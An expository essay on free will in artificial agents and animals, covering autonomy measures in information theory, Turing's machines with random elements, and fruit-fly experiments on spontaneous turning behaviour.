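# Free will in artificial agents that are not fully determined by their inputs

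## The argument and the terms it needs

Free will is commonly defined as an agent's capacity to choose among several courses of action and to control what it then does. Philosophers have mostly discussed it in human beings, because courts and ordinary people treat it as a precondition for holding someone responsible. The best-known dispute is about determinism, the thesis that the whole earlier state of the world and the laws of nature together allow only one possible future. If determinism is true, it is not obvious how anyone could ever have acted differently.

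A smaller body of work is about free will in animals and machines. List (2024) points out in *Can AI systems have free will?* that writers on AI have paid much more attention to whether AI systems could be moral agents or have feelings than to whether they could have free will. One argument, set out below, starts from the everyday observation that a cat or a computer program does not always respond to the same stimulus in the same way.

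1. The input that reaches the agent does not fix what the agent does.
2. So something in the agent settles what it does.
3. So the agent has some freedom, or some form of free will.

Input here means whatever reaches an agent from outside while it operates, such as a flash of light for an insect or a typed instruction for a program.

The neurobiologists Martin Heisenberg and Björn Brembs have made roughly this argument about animals, and the physicist Hans Briegel has made it about learning machines. The closest work on software is Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They define an agent by its ability to respond to a stimulus by changing state, to change state without a stimulus (which they call autonomy), and to change the rules by which it changes state. This definition is close to the argument's starting point, but they conclude that an artificial agent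 can be a moral agent, something whose actions are good or evil, without having free will or mental states.

List thinks this starting point is the wrong place to look. He advises against judging whether an AI system has free will by looking for indeterminism in its algorithms or asking whether its behaviour is unpredictable.

Both inferences in the argument need further support. If the input does not determine the behaviour, nothing in the agent may determine it either, because the outcome may be a matter of chance. If something in the agent does determine it, that could be a goal or a judgement, but it could also be the position of a switch. How serious these gaps are depends on what the first premise means, and it could mean at least four things.

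### Four claims about what the input leaves open

1. The present input does not fix the agent's behaviour.
2. The whole history of the agent's input, up to and including the present, does not fix it.
3. That history together with the agent's make-up does not fix it. The make-up is what the agent starts with before it receives any input: its genes, or its design and initial program.
4. The whole earlier state of the world does not fix it.

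Each claim in the list is stronger than the one before it. If the whole earlier state of the world leaves the behaviour open, then so does any part of that state, so anyone who accepts the last claim must accept the other three. The earlier claims don't imply the later ones, and only the last is incompatible with determinism.

The claim that the present input does not fully determine behavior is true of almost anything with a memory. Pressing a button on a vending machine produces a drink only if someone has already put in coins. The coins were input too, so the full record of inputs determines whether a drink comes out.

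The claim about the whole input history is nearly as easy to satisfy, because what a thing does usually depends on its make-up as well as its inputs. A stone and a rubber ball dropped from the same height behave differently when they land. The boundary between input history and make-up is also partly a choice. A language model's training counts as input history if the agent begins before training, and as make-up if the agent begins at deployment. Moving the boundary can therefore change which claim fits the machine without changing the machine.

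If an agent's history and make-up together do not fix what it does, there must be chance, meaning variation that the input and the agent's internal state leave open. (The internal state is what the agent carries from one moment to the next, such as memory, goals and learned settings.) Chance in this sense can exist even if determinism is true. An animal's genes do not specify the position of every molecule in its nerve cells. Hills (2019), in *Neurocognitive free will*, lists several sources of noise in the nervous system, including the random opening and closing of ion channels and the irregular release of chemicals at the junctions between cells. He treats all of these as consistent with a deterministic universe, though he does not rule out that brains also amplify undetermined quantum events. So two animals with the same genes and the same history of stimuli could behave differently in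 a deterministic universe.

The claim about history and make-up therefore depends on how finely one describes the make-up. In a deterministic world, if the make-up included every particle of the newborn animal and the input included every later physical influence on it, the two together would fix everything the animal did. The claim is interesting only at the coarser level of genes, designs and stimuli.

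If a program uses pseudo-random numbers, its history and make-up together still fix its behaviour, however erratic that behaviour looks to a user. A rule computes these numbers, which look like the result of chance, from a starting number called the seed. The seed is part of the make-up if the programmer wrote it into the program, and it is input if the program reads it off a clock when it starts.

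Behavioural experiments cannot test the claim about the whole earlier state of the world. An experimenter can repeat a stimulus or reset a program to an earlier state, but cannot restore the rest of the universe. Evidence that an agent varies its response under the same stimulus can support any of the first three claims. Someone who thinks that freedom requires an open future needs the last claim, and the argument looks stronger than it is when a reader treats evidence for one of the first three as evidence for the last.

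### Internal state and chance, in bits

Information theory can separate the part of behaviour that the internal state determines from the part left to chance. Its basic quantity is entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. Entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and an outcome that is certain has 0.

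Let Y be an agent's output, X its input and S its internal state. Then

H(Y|X) = I(Y;S|X) + H(Y|X,S)

H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about the output for someone who knows the input. If it is zero, the input fixes the output. I(Y;S|X) is how much that uncertainty shrinks when they also learn the internal state. H(Y|X,S) is the uncertainty that still remains, which is chance as defined above. The equation holds for every system because I(Y;S|X) is by definition the difference between the other two quantities, so we can't infer from it what kind of thing S is.

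Three household devices show how it works. Each example assumes that all possible inputs are equally likely, and that all possible hidden states are too.

The simplest artificial agent is a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is colder than the set temperature and off when it is warmer. Anyone who knows both temperatures knows what the heating will do.

Another example is a lamp with a single button that switches it on if it was off and off if it was on. Someone who knows only that the button was pressed needs one more bit of information, whether the lamp was lit before, to know whether it is lit now.

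In the last device, each press triggers a fair coin toss inside the lamp, and the lamp lights if the coin lands heads. Knowing whether the lamp was lit before does not help predict whether it will light.

| Device | Open, given the input | Settled by the internal state | Left to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Lamp that each press toggles | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
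| Lamp lit by a coin toss at each press | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The figures for the coin-toss lamp cover only moments when someone presses the button. If nobody presses it half the time, and the lamp then stays as it was, the one bit splits into half a bit from the internal state and half a bit from chance.

In both lamps the input leaves the behaviour as open as it could be for a device with two outputs, yet nobody calls either lamp free. The argument's second step is true of the toggling lamp, because something in the lamp settles whether it lights. It is true of the coin-toss lamp only if the coin counts as part of the agent. A defender of the argument could reply that the lamps do have a very small amount of freedom, in the sense in which an engineer speaks of a joint's degrees of freedom. The conclusion would then be true, but it would no longer be about free will. The argument applies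 even to many real thermostats, which switch the heating on at a slightly lower temperature than they switch it off at, and leave it as it was in the gap between. If the readings "too cold", "in the gap" and "too warm" are equally likely, the input leaves a third of a bit open and the thermostat's internal state settles all of it.

The division between state and chance also depends on what the observer includes in S. Suppose the maker replaces the coin with a pseudo-random number generator. The lamp's one bit then comes from the state for someone who includes the generator's seed and current position in S, but it is chance for the owner, who sees only a lamp and a button. Floridi and Sanders similarly hold that whether something is an agent, and hence whether it is autonomous, depends on a "level of abstraction", the set of features someone chooses to describe it by.

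Their notion of autonomy, the ability to change state without a stimulus, also classifies simple devices differently from the argument's first premise. The toggling lamp's input does not determine its output, but the lamp lacks this ability because it changes only when someone presses the button. An alarm clock has the ability, since it goes off without anyone touching it.

### An existing measure of autonomy

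Nils Bertschinger and colleagues turned a quantity of this kind into a measure of autonomy in *Autonomy* (2008), and called the proposal tentative. They take a system and its environment, and ask how much the system's last state adds to a prediction of its next state for someone who already knows the environment's history. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, restates the formula as

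Aₘ = H(Vₜ | Eₜ₋₁, …, Eₜ₋ₘ) − H(Vₜ | Vₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁, …, Eₜ₋ₘ)

where Vₜ is the state of the system at time t, Vₜ₋₁ its state one step earlier, and the Es are the states of the environment over the past m steps. Put the next state in place of the output, the last state in place of S and the environment's history in place of X, and this is the middle quantity of the earlier equation, I(Y;S|X). Chance drops out. The coin-toss lamp, with a press at every step, has an autonomy of 0 bits, and the toggling lamp has 1.

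The measure excludes chance, which seems right. In a deterministic agent, as Albantakis notes, the subtracted term is zero, so everything about the agent that the environment's history does not determine counts as autonomy. A fully deterministic machine can therefore have as much autonomy in this sense as its number of states allows, which may surprise people who connect freedom with indeterminism.

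The toggling lamp's autonomy can also depend on the length of the record. If half of all lamps leave the factory on and half off, even a complete list of presses leaves one bit of uncertainty about a lamp's state. But if they all leave the factory off, the complete list determines the state, and the lamp's autonomy falls to zero. Albantakis raises the related, still open question of whether an agent's memory of past states of its environment should add to its autonomy or be discounted because what it remembers came from outside.

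Bertschinger and colleagues write that their proposal works well when the system cannot influence its environment and the two do not interact "synergetically", meaning that neither alone accounts for the effect. When the system fully controls its environment, they recommend ignoring the environment's history and measuring how well the system's last state predicts its next. When influence runs both ways, observed correlations are not enough to tell which side caused what. For that case they define a causal version, which requires knowing how the system and environment interact.

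Synergy remains a problem even for the causal version, and the toggling lamp is about as pure an example as possible. Suppose presses and pauses are equally likely. Someone who knows either the lamp's last state or whether there was a press, but not both, is missing one bit about the next state, and the other fact supplies it. One could therefore give all the credit to the lamp or all of it to the finger, with equal justification. Comparing only successive states of the lamp, without the environment, gives 0 bits, because the last state alone doesn't help predict the next.

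A second piece of formal work, Biehl and Polani's *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017), deals with chance directly. It tries to define action inside a system whose rules already determine everything that happens, either with certainty or by probabilities. Biehl and Polani propose that an agent acts when another possible version of it, in exactly the same surroundings, would have continued differently. They show that in a standard model of an agent and its environment, actions in this sense occur exactly when the current state of the environment leaves the agent's next state uncertain. This formally defines the argument's first premise. They acknowledge that the definition counts random events as actions, which they call counterintuitive. They leave it to a future account of goals, or of what counts as an entity, to exclude such events, and add that the usefulness of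 random number generators might be a reason not to exclude them.

### What philosophers require of free will

Most philosophers take one of three positions. Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Libertarianism, which is unrelated to the political view of the same name, is the view that free will exists and requires determinism to be false. Free-will scepticism is the view that nobody has the kind of free will needed for deserved praise or blame.

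The online index PhilPapers asked professional philosophers about free will in 2020. According to PhilPapers' *Free will*, 59 percent of the 1,758 respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19 percent libertarianism and 11 percent "no free will". Most sceptics state their view less bluntly than "no free will", so the 11 percent is only a rough guide to their number. In the part of the survey comparable with 2009, compatibilism rose from 59 to 63 percent and the other two views each fell by a point or two.

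Probably no position on this list would accept the argument as it stands. The claims about input, history and make-up don't help a libertarian, since all of them can be true in a deterministic world. A libertarian does need the claim about the whole earlier state of the world, but it is not sufficient for free will, since a coin-toss lamp with a truly indeterministic coin would meet it. A compatibilist does not need determinism to be false and will want to know what sort of internal state the agent has. For a sceptic, neither the internal state nor chance helps, because the agent did not create the state it started with and does not control how a coin lands.

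These positions rest on two requirements for free will that most philosophers accept in some form. The first is alternative possibilities, which means that more than one course of action is open to the agent at the time of choice. The second is control, which means that the agent's own goals and judgements make the difference to what it does. List adds a third requirement, that the agent must be capable of acting on goals and beliefs.

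The requirement of alternative possibilities is the more contested of the two. Harry Frankfurt rejected it, and so did Daniel Dennett in some of his writings. Dennett's example is Martin Luther, who stood by his criticism of the Catholic Church and reportedly said that he could do no other. Dennett argued that we regard this as a free act because it was fully Luther's own. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. Whether Luther had an alternative depends on what "could" means. Many compatibilists define it so that an agent in a deterministic world can have alternatives, for instance by asking what the agent would do in slightly different circumstances. Libertarians want alternatives that remain when every circumstance is the same.

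On that stricter reading the two requirements conflict, as the entropy equation shows. If an agent's input leaves one bit of its action undetermined, then the more of that bit its goals and judgements determine, the less remains undetermined given them. If they determine all of it, the agent has control but only one possible action given its state of mind, and if they determine none of it, both actions are possible but the agent controls neither. The compatibilist reading avoids this conflict because it allows the alternatives to come from different states the agent might have been in.

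Hills proposes a different solution, in which the source of the noise matters less than the source of the decision to turn it up or down. An agent can use chance deliberately, as people do when they run out of good ideas and start trying things at random. He cites experiments in which people had to produce unpredictable sequences of numbers. Their sequences became more predictable when a second task competed for their attention, which suggests that effortful control helps produce the unpredictability. If so, an agent with a high H(Y|X,S) at a given moment has not necessarily lost control, since it may have chosen to be unpredictable.

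This improves on the coin-toss lamp, where nothing regulates the coin, but it is not yet enough to identify free agents. The bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which Hills also describes, keeps swimming while conditions improve and turns in a random new direction when they get worse. Its internal state controls when it moves at random, which helps it survive. Hills requires much more for free will, including a hierarchy of goals and deliberation about alternatives.

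## Turing's computer with a random element

The mathematician Alan Turing was one of the first people to write about machines that make random choices. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he described a "digital computer with a random element", whose program can include an instruction to throw a die and store the result. He noted that some people said such a machine had free will, but added that he "would not use this phrase" himself.

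He gave no reason. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited *The Essential Turing* (2004), suggests that Turing may have thought a random element was not enough for free will without cognition and initiative. Copeland also suggests that Turing may have disliked the term "free will", much as he found the question whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss. This second explanation seems less likely, because Turing used the term without complaint in a BBC radio talk the following year.

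In the talk, Turing raised a difficulty with making a computer behave like a brain. Such behaviour seems to involve free will, but a programmed computer can do only one thing at each step. He thought that our feeling of free will might be an illusion, or that we might really have free will although nothing in our behaviour reveals it. He did not know how to decide between these possibilities, but in either case a machine that imitates a brain must at least appear to have free will. He suggested that one way to achieve this was to let "a roulette wheel or a supply of radium" determine some of what the machine does.

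### A tape of random figures

In a lecture from about the same time, Turing proposed that every learning machine have a tape with a random series of 0s and 1s and use these figures in its choices. The machine's behaviour would then not be "by any means completely determined by the experiences to which it was subjected". This is very close to the first premise of the argument for free will, but Turing wanted the tape for practical reasons and drew no conclusion about freedom.

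Turing noted that an experimenter could fake some of the choices. Suppose the experimenter dictates ten two-way choices to one machine, while other machines take theirs from their tapes. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences of choices, so about one undirected machine in 1,024 will match the directed one. Turing wrote "one machine in 1024 or more", presumably because a different sequence might turn out equally well. The figure is an average, and the probability of at least one match in a batch of 1,024 machines is 1 − (1023/1024)¹⁰²⁴, or about 63 percent.

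The directed machine and its lucky match go through the same ten steps. The experimenter supplies the directed machine with ten bits of input, and the lucky machine reads ten bits from its tape. The two machines do not differ in their goals or reasoning, so someone who calls only the lucky machine free has to base this entirely on where the bits came from.

The tape is also less random than it seems, because its figures are fixed once it has been made, like a seed written into a program. Two machines with copies of the same tape and the same experiences would behave alike.

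Another practical reason for the random element was that it could help with search. Turing compared learning to looking for a form of behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and thought that random trials would often find one sooner than a systematic search. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Systematic search works better in this case. The only such number is 81, which someone counting up from 51 reaches on the 31st try, while random guessing with repeats takes 149 tries on average. As Turing said, the random method suits problems with many solutions, where a systematic search might begin in a long stretch without any.

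### The generator in the Ferranti Mark I

At Turing's request, the Ferranti Mark I computer had an instruction that produced a random number from irregular electrical fluctuations, or noise. The machine was the first commercially produced electronic computer that stored its own programs. Ferranti developed it from a prototype at Manchester University, where Turing worked.

*Alan Turing's Manual for the Ferranti Mk. I* (2000), a transcription of the handbook he wrote for the machine's programmers, describes the instruction, which had the code /W. It put 20 random binary digits into the accumulator, the part of the machine that held the results of arithmetic. The machine's state at one step normally determined its state at the next, but with /W it did not, and Turing called the resulting behaviour "stochastic", or chance-controlled. Elsewhere in the handbook he notes another exception, which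 is that when the machine reads a character from an input tape, its next state depends on both that character and its last state. Turing meant this only as practical guidance for programmers, but he separated internal state, input and chance in the same way as the entropy equation does.

Turing's example of a suitable problem was finding the probability that a man walking through New York returns to his starting point before he has walked twenty blocks. The man tosses a coin twice at every street corner to choose one of four directions. Each corner uses two random digits, so two /W instructions supply enough for a whole walk. A programmer could estimate the probability by simulating many walks and counting the returns.

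According to Rylands Collections' *A new era for Manchester computing* (2026), the programmer Christopher Strachey used the generator to make the computer write "love letters" from preset sentence patterns and words. Strachey determined which letters were possible, and the machine, which had no feelings about the recipient, selected among them at random.

Petzold (2007), in *Computers, Randomness, and Alan Turing*, quotes the historian Martin Campbell-Kelly, who says that the numbers were not particularly random, that programs were hard to debug because they did not run the same way twice, and that people stopped using the instruction. (Programmers today mostly use pseudo-random numbers, which anyone with the seed can reproduce.) The poor quality of the numbers matters little to the question of free will, since even a source that gave a 1 55 percent of the time would leave about 0.99 bits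 of randomness in each digit. The debugging problem is more relevant, because the programmers could not tolerate a machine that did different things with the same program and the same input, and the argument takes this behavior as a sign of freedom.

### A machine driven by the digits of pi

In a 1948 report, Turing called a machine "partially random" if a random process chooses between alternative operations at some points. He then described machines that only appear partially random. One of them uses the digits of π instead of a die to make its choices.

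A machine that takes its choices from the digits of π might turn left when the next digit is odd and right when it is even. The first ten decimals of π are 1415926535, so it turns left, right, left, left, left, right, right, left, left, left. An onlooker sees no pattern, but anyone who knows the rule can predict every turn. Turing held that observers cannot normally tell such a machine from one with a random element. He therefore said in his radio talk that a roulette wheel or radium was "not really even necessary" for a machine to appear free.

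The two machines fall in different places among the four claims about what leaves an agent's behaviour open.

| What does not fix the behaviour | Machine driven by radium | Machine driven by π |
|---|---|---|
| The present input | True | True |
| The whole history of its input | True | True |
| That history and its make-up | True | False |
| The whole earlier state of the world | True if nothing earlier determines when atoms decay | False |

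The claim about input history is true of the π machine only because a machine with another rule, such as one that uses the digits of √2, would respond differently to the same inputs. A roulette wheel may differ from radium in the last row because it is large enough that ordinary mechanics might determine where the ball lands. If so, a machine that relies on the wheel is random only to people who cannot do the calculation. Turing allowed for this possibility with both devices. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot points out that a machine with a roulette wheel could have behaved differently only in the sense that the wheel could have stopped elsewhere.

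### Whether a machine can originate anything

Turing's critics were more concerned with where a machine's behaviour comes from than with whether that behaviour is open. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform (quoted in Proudfoot).

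Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester, complained in 1949 that a machine solves only the problems people give it, by a method its operator has arranged in advance. He would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, "and not by the chance fall of symbols". Adding a random element does not answer his objection, because he rejected chance as well as prearrangement. He would have rejected Strachey's love letters for both reasons, since the program put randomly chosen words into prearranged sentence patterns.

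Turing agreed that Lovelace had described how people used computers in his day. But he replied that someone can give an order without knowing what will follow from it, just as a gardener can plant a seed without understanding germination. If a program led to something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated something.

He also reported that machines often surprised him, largely because he worked out what they would do in a "hurried, slipshod fashion". This weakens the evidence, since a surprise that more careful arithmetic would have prevented is mostly due to his arithmetic. Turing expected critics to give the machine no credit for surprising him. He answered that appreciating a surprise takes as much of a creative mental act when it comes from a person or a book as when it comes from a machine. That may be so, but a die can surprise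 people too, and nobody thinks that it originates the number it lands on. The requirement that the result be interesting as well as unexpected matters more here than the surprise.

Turing's appeal to learning is stronger. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it with rewards, punishments and instructions. Its teacher would know little about its inner workings, and its working rules would change as it learned. In a 1947 lecture, Turing compared such a machine to a pupil who has learned much from his teacher but added even more through his own work. Teachers do not usually claim credit for their pupils' discoveries. Turing also applied the objection to people, asking who could be certain that his own original work had not grown from a seed his teachers planted.

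Turing saw that an experimenter could rig this education by choosing lessons that build a structure he had intended from the start. He called that "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. Turing's own trick of faking ten choices comes fairly close to it. If a machine does well after such help, its success is partly the experimenter's doing. One machine in 1,024 would make the same choices from its tape without help, but its success would be partly luck, which is no closer to what Jefferson wanted.

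### Three readings of Turing

Proudfoot says that Seth Lloyd, Scott Aaronson and others read Turing as holding that the mind is indeterministic, unpredictable or uncomputable, and that this solves the problem of free will. An early unpublished essay, which Turing possibly wrote as a student, gives this reading some support. In it he says that the will can determine what atoms do in at least a small part of the brain, and that the rest of the body amplifies the effect. The physicist Arthur Eddington had proposed something similar in a popular book, which Turing borrowed from his school library for nearly three months in total. Much later, Turing's colleague Max Newman recalled Turing's "deep-seated conviction" that the real brain has a roulette wheel somewhere in it.

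Newman's recollection is evidence that Turing believed that chance operates in the brain. It is weaker evidence that he thought chance makes us free, and Copeland says nobody knows whether he would have drawn that conclusion. Turing was also willing to replace the radium with the digits of π. This counts against the indeterminist reading, but not decisively, because he offered π only as a way to make the computer appear free.

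Copeland thinks Turing was interested in imitation. Even if the brain is partially random, a deterministic computer could imitate it convincingly, and Turing thought it reasonable to call such a computer a brain even if its apparent freedom was a sham. In a later passage that Proudfoot quotes, Copeland says that Turing called this appearance "mere sham", but Turing said so only on the assumption that we have a kind of free will that behaviour cannot reveal.

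Proudfoot starts from Turing's remark in the 1948 report that intelligence is an "emotional" concept. He meant that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Philosophers call such concepts response-dependent. Colour is a common example, since on this view a tomato is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light. Proudfoot extends the idea to free will, so that something has free will if and only if it appears to have it to normal observers in normal conditions. For a machine, the normal observer is a teacher who does not know its inner workings, and the normal conditions are a course of teaching. A deterministic machine can meet this standard, so the view is a form of compatibilism.

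Proudfoot's reading better explains why Turing was willing to say that a machine had originated something. Copeland's stays closer to the radio talk, which mentions only the appearance of free will, and Turing never called free will an emotional concept. Proudfoot's definition is also more demanding than Turing's view of intelligence. Turing did not think a machine had to pass his test to be intelligent, but under Proudfoot's definition an agent that never appears free cannot be free.

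### What happens when someone learns to predict the machine

Turing wrote that one man might consider a machine intelligent while another did not, because the other had "found out the rules of its behaviour". If free will works the same way, a machine could lose it without changing at all, which would be strange. Suppose a teacher spends a month with a π machine and comes to regard it as free, until a mechanic tells him the rule. If the machine's freedom depended on the teacher's response, it would lose that freedom when he learned the rule.

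Under Proudfoot's definition, the teacher's new opinion does not count because he is no longer a normal observer, just as a tomato stays red when someone looks at it through green glass. But the comparison with colour fails here, because a physicist who learns why tomatoes look red still sees them as red, whereas the teacher who learns the rule will probably stop seeing choices. If every newspaper printed the rule, either the machine would lose its freedom, or "normal" would have to be defined as "ignorant of the rule".

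Being able to predict an agent does not always make it seem less free to us. Someone may know a friend well enough to be sure that she will hand in a lost wallet, without thinking her any less free. That prediction is based on what she values. Someone who predicts the π machine's turns uses a list of digits, and learns that the machine's goals, if it has any, made no difference to those turns. So whether someone can predict an agent matters less than what they have to know to do it, which is a fact about the agent rather than the observer.

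Unpredictability also does little to establish free will. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one. The program was deterministic but unpredictable for practical purposes, and Turing did not suggest that it had free will.

### Radium and the free will theorem

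If quantum theory is complete in its usual form, no mechanic's explanation of the radium machine would let anyone predict its behavior. The theory gives only a probability that an atom will decay within a certain time, and Eddington had argued that better predictions were impossible even in principle. The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen went further and called particles themselves "free" in *The Free Will Theorem* (2006) and *The Strong Free Will Theorem* (2009). Their theorem is about measurements of spin, a quantum property of particles, so it does not apply directly to the decay of radium.

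The 2009 version makes three assumptions:

1. For a certain kind of particle, measuring the square of the spin in three perpendicular directions always gives 1 twice and 0 once.
2. Physicists can prepare two such particles as twins, which give the same result for the same direction however far apart they are.
3. Two experimenters, too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time, can each freely choose which directions to measure, and neither one's choice affects the other's particle.

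The conclusion is that a particle's response is not a function of anything that happened earlier in the universe. Suppose it were. The experimenter could have chosen any direction, so the past would have to determine a response for each. The twin's response for a direction cannot depend on which other directions the distant experimenter measures. The particle's response must match its twin's, so it cannot depend on them either. The past would therefore assign each direction a single 0 or 1, with exactly one 0 in every perpendicular triple. But no such assignment is possible for a certain set of 33 directions.

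"Freely" in the last assumption means that the past does not fix the experimenters' choices. The theorem shows that if their choices are free in this sense, the particles' responses are too. It does not refute determinism, because a determinist will reject the assumption that the experimenters choose freely.

This is a very thin sense of "free", meaning only that the whole earlier state of the world does not fix the particle's behaviour. Conway and Kochen argue that the particle's responses are not simply random either, because random numbers could have been drawn in advance and would then belong to the past, like the figures on Turing's tape. Sheldon Goldstein and colleagues, in *What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually Prove?* (2010), dispute that this rules out theories with chance built into them. Even if Conway and Kochen are right, a particle has no goals or judgements that could affect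 how it responds.

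## Fruit flies that turn without a stimulus

Turing deliberately put chance into a machine. Animals also vary their behaviour, and biologists disagree about whether this variation is a flaw in their nervous systems or something their brains evolved to produce. When the geneticist Martin Heisenberg began studying fruit flies, most of his colleagues treated the brain as a device that turns stimuli into movements. In 1979, he and Reinhard Wolf reported that flies kept changing how they turned when nothing around them changed. According to Brembs, in *The Importance of Being Active* (2008), this observation was one reason Heisenberg gave up his colleagues' view of the brain.

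Noise in the nervous system could also produce these turns, so the observation was not decisive. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) therefore examined whether the timing of the turns looked like noise.

### The fly in the white drum

The experimenters glued young female flies to small copper hooks. The next day they hung each fly from a torque meter inside a cylinder 58 millimetres across. The fly could beat its wings but not rotate. Twenty times a second for half an hour, the meter recorded the force with which the fly tried to turn left or right.

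A fly in free flight travels fairly straight between abrupt turns, which can change its direction by 90 degrees in a twentieth of a second. When a fly is attached to a hook, these turns appear as short spikes in its turning force. Maye and colleagues measured the intervals between spikes and excluded any fly that produced fewer than 300.

The experiment compared three groups of 13 flies. The main group saw only an evenly lit white wall, and nothing they did affected what they saw. The second group's wall had one black stripe, and a motor rotated the wall against the fly's turning force so that the fly could steer. The third group could steer in the same way, but their wall had an even pattern of dashes and no landmark. Flies are known to respond to a stripe, so stimuli certainly affected the second group.

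The flies facing the white wall kept turning. If each stimulus had a fixed response, a constant stimulus would have produced constant behaviour. What Maye and colleagues call the "robot hypothesis" could still explain the turning. On this view, the brain has fixed responses but noise disturbs them.

A fly facing a white wall may still feel its own wings and the hook, so the wall doesn't remove all input. *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (Brembs, 2010) describes experiments on a leech's nervous system isolated from the rest of the body, where no sense organ could have supplied a hidden stimulus. The nervous system still responded to the same electrical pulse sometimes with the signals for swimming and sometimes with those for crawling.

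### Tests for noise

The simplest kind of noise would make a turn equally likely at every moment. Maye and colleagues generated 13 artificial series with such noise, one for each fly in the main group. All three groups of real flies deviated more from ideal randomness than the artificial series did (p < 0.03 for each group, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 3% of the time). The flies also had more long intervals between turns than this noise would produce.

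Noise whose rate fluctuates at random can also produce these long intervals, so Maye and colleagues tested whether the order of the intervals mattered. They calculated the correlation dimension, a measure of structure, for each fly's sequence of intervals, then shuffled the sequence 1,000 times, which keeps the lengths of the intervals but destroys their order. The average probability of getting the original value from a shuffled sequence was below 5 percent in all three groups of flies and above 5 percent for artificial series with a fluctuating rate. The length of an interval in a real fly therefore depends partly on earlier intervals.

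Maye and colleagues concluded that this ruled out any noise with a fluctuating rate. That seems too strong, because each new rate in their artificial series was independent of the last. A series whose rate drifted slowly, as a fly's arousal might, would also lose its order when shuffled.

They also tried two cascades of random processes, in which each process sets the rate of the next, because such cascades can have memory. If the intervals are unrelated, fluctuations in their running total grow as the square root of the number of intervals, so a different growth rate is a sign of memory. All three groups of flies departed from the square-root rule (p < 0.001). The better cascade did too, but by significantly less than the main group of flies, to which they had fitted it.

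In the last test, Maye and colleagues used part of each recording to predict the rest, with models ranging from linear to strongly nonlinear. In a linear system, doubling a disturbance doubles its effect, while in a nonlinear one it may not. The nonlinear models were slightly better at predicting the intervals and more clearly better at predicting the raw turning force. Maye and colleagues took this to rule out every model that is essentially random, though they accepted that some noise was also present.

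Maye and colleagues adapted a simulated agent to find out what sort of nonlinear system might produce the flies' turns. The agent had three linked signal generators. One activated the other two, which produced left and right turns and inhibited each other. When the agent was adjusted to turn like a fly, the forecasting test found no sign of nonlinearity. The test found one only when the generators ran in an unstable range, where the agent no longer turned like a fly. Maye and colleagues inferred that the circuits in a fly's brain are unstable. This inference is probably the weakest step in the paper, because it relies on a single model that they tuned by hand, and no setting produced both fly-like turning and a sign of nonlinearity.

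### How a small difference grows

Instability means that a tiny difference in a system's state grows until it affects the system's whole behaviour. A standard example, which Maye and colleagues used for comparison, is the logistic map. It multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by one minus itself, then by 3.9, and repeats these steps on the result.

The first step takes 0.200 to 0.624 and 0.201 to 0.626. After eleven steps, the two sequences have reached 0.345 and 0.717. If a number above one half meant a right turn, two flies whose brains differed by one part in two hundred would now turn in opposite directions. With a multiplier of 2 instead of 3.9, the rule is still nonlinear but no longer unstable, and both sequences settle at 0.5.

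This rule involves no chance, because a start at exactly 0.200 always leads to the same numbers. But someone who could measure the starting number to only two decimal places would record 0.20 in both cases and could not predict which way the fly would turn. For that person the turn would count as chance, as the pseudo-random lamp's light did for its owner.

Small disturbances also occur all the time in a real brain, and an unstable circuit could amplify one into a turn. If the disturbance is a quantum event that nothing earlier determined, then nothing earlier determined the turn either. If it is the jostling of molecules in a deterministic world, the whole earlier state of the world fixed the turn, but the recordings would look the same.

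Maye and colleagues say that the processes behind the behaviour may well be deterministic. Brembs adds that nobody knows whether the disturbances are truly random, although he thinks quantum events must make some contribution because they occur. The experiment is good evidence that the present input does not determine what a fly does, but it provides no evidence about whether the whole earlier state of the world does.

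### Flies with the same genes

The 39 flies may have differed in their genes and past, and several later studies have tried to hold these constant. de Bivort, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Quantification of Behavioral Individuality From 80 Million Decisions Across 183,000 Flies*, pooled about a decade of experiments in which flies walked through Y-shaped mazes. On average the flies turned right 49.6 percent of the time, but individual flies had their own biases, some strong. Such differences appear even between flies with the same genes and upbringing.

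De Bivort and colleagues suggest that accidents of development partly explain why individual flies tend to turn one way. *High-resolution analysis of individual Drosophila melanogaster larvae uncovers individual variability in locomotion* cites an earlier finding that random differences in the wiring of certain visual neurons explained why adult flies behaved differently in a visual task. These differences arise before the behaviour begins, and the fly then carries them with it, much as Turing's machine would carry its tape. An accident of wiring that makes a fly usually turn right doesn't seem to make the fly any freer.

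These habits can also depend on the setting. Mathejczyk, Knief and colleagues (2026), in *Individuality across environmental context in Drosophila melanogaster*, tested 400 flies in eight situations. Flies that walked fast at one temperature also tended to walk fast at another (correlation about 0.8), but their speed in a round arena barely predicted their speed in a Y-maze. In a separate experiment, tethered flies saw bright stripes on a dark background. Each fly took an arbitrary heading and kept it for the whole recording, but the headings varied from day to day. Neither the scene nor a lasting trait of the fly seems to have determined the heading.

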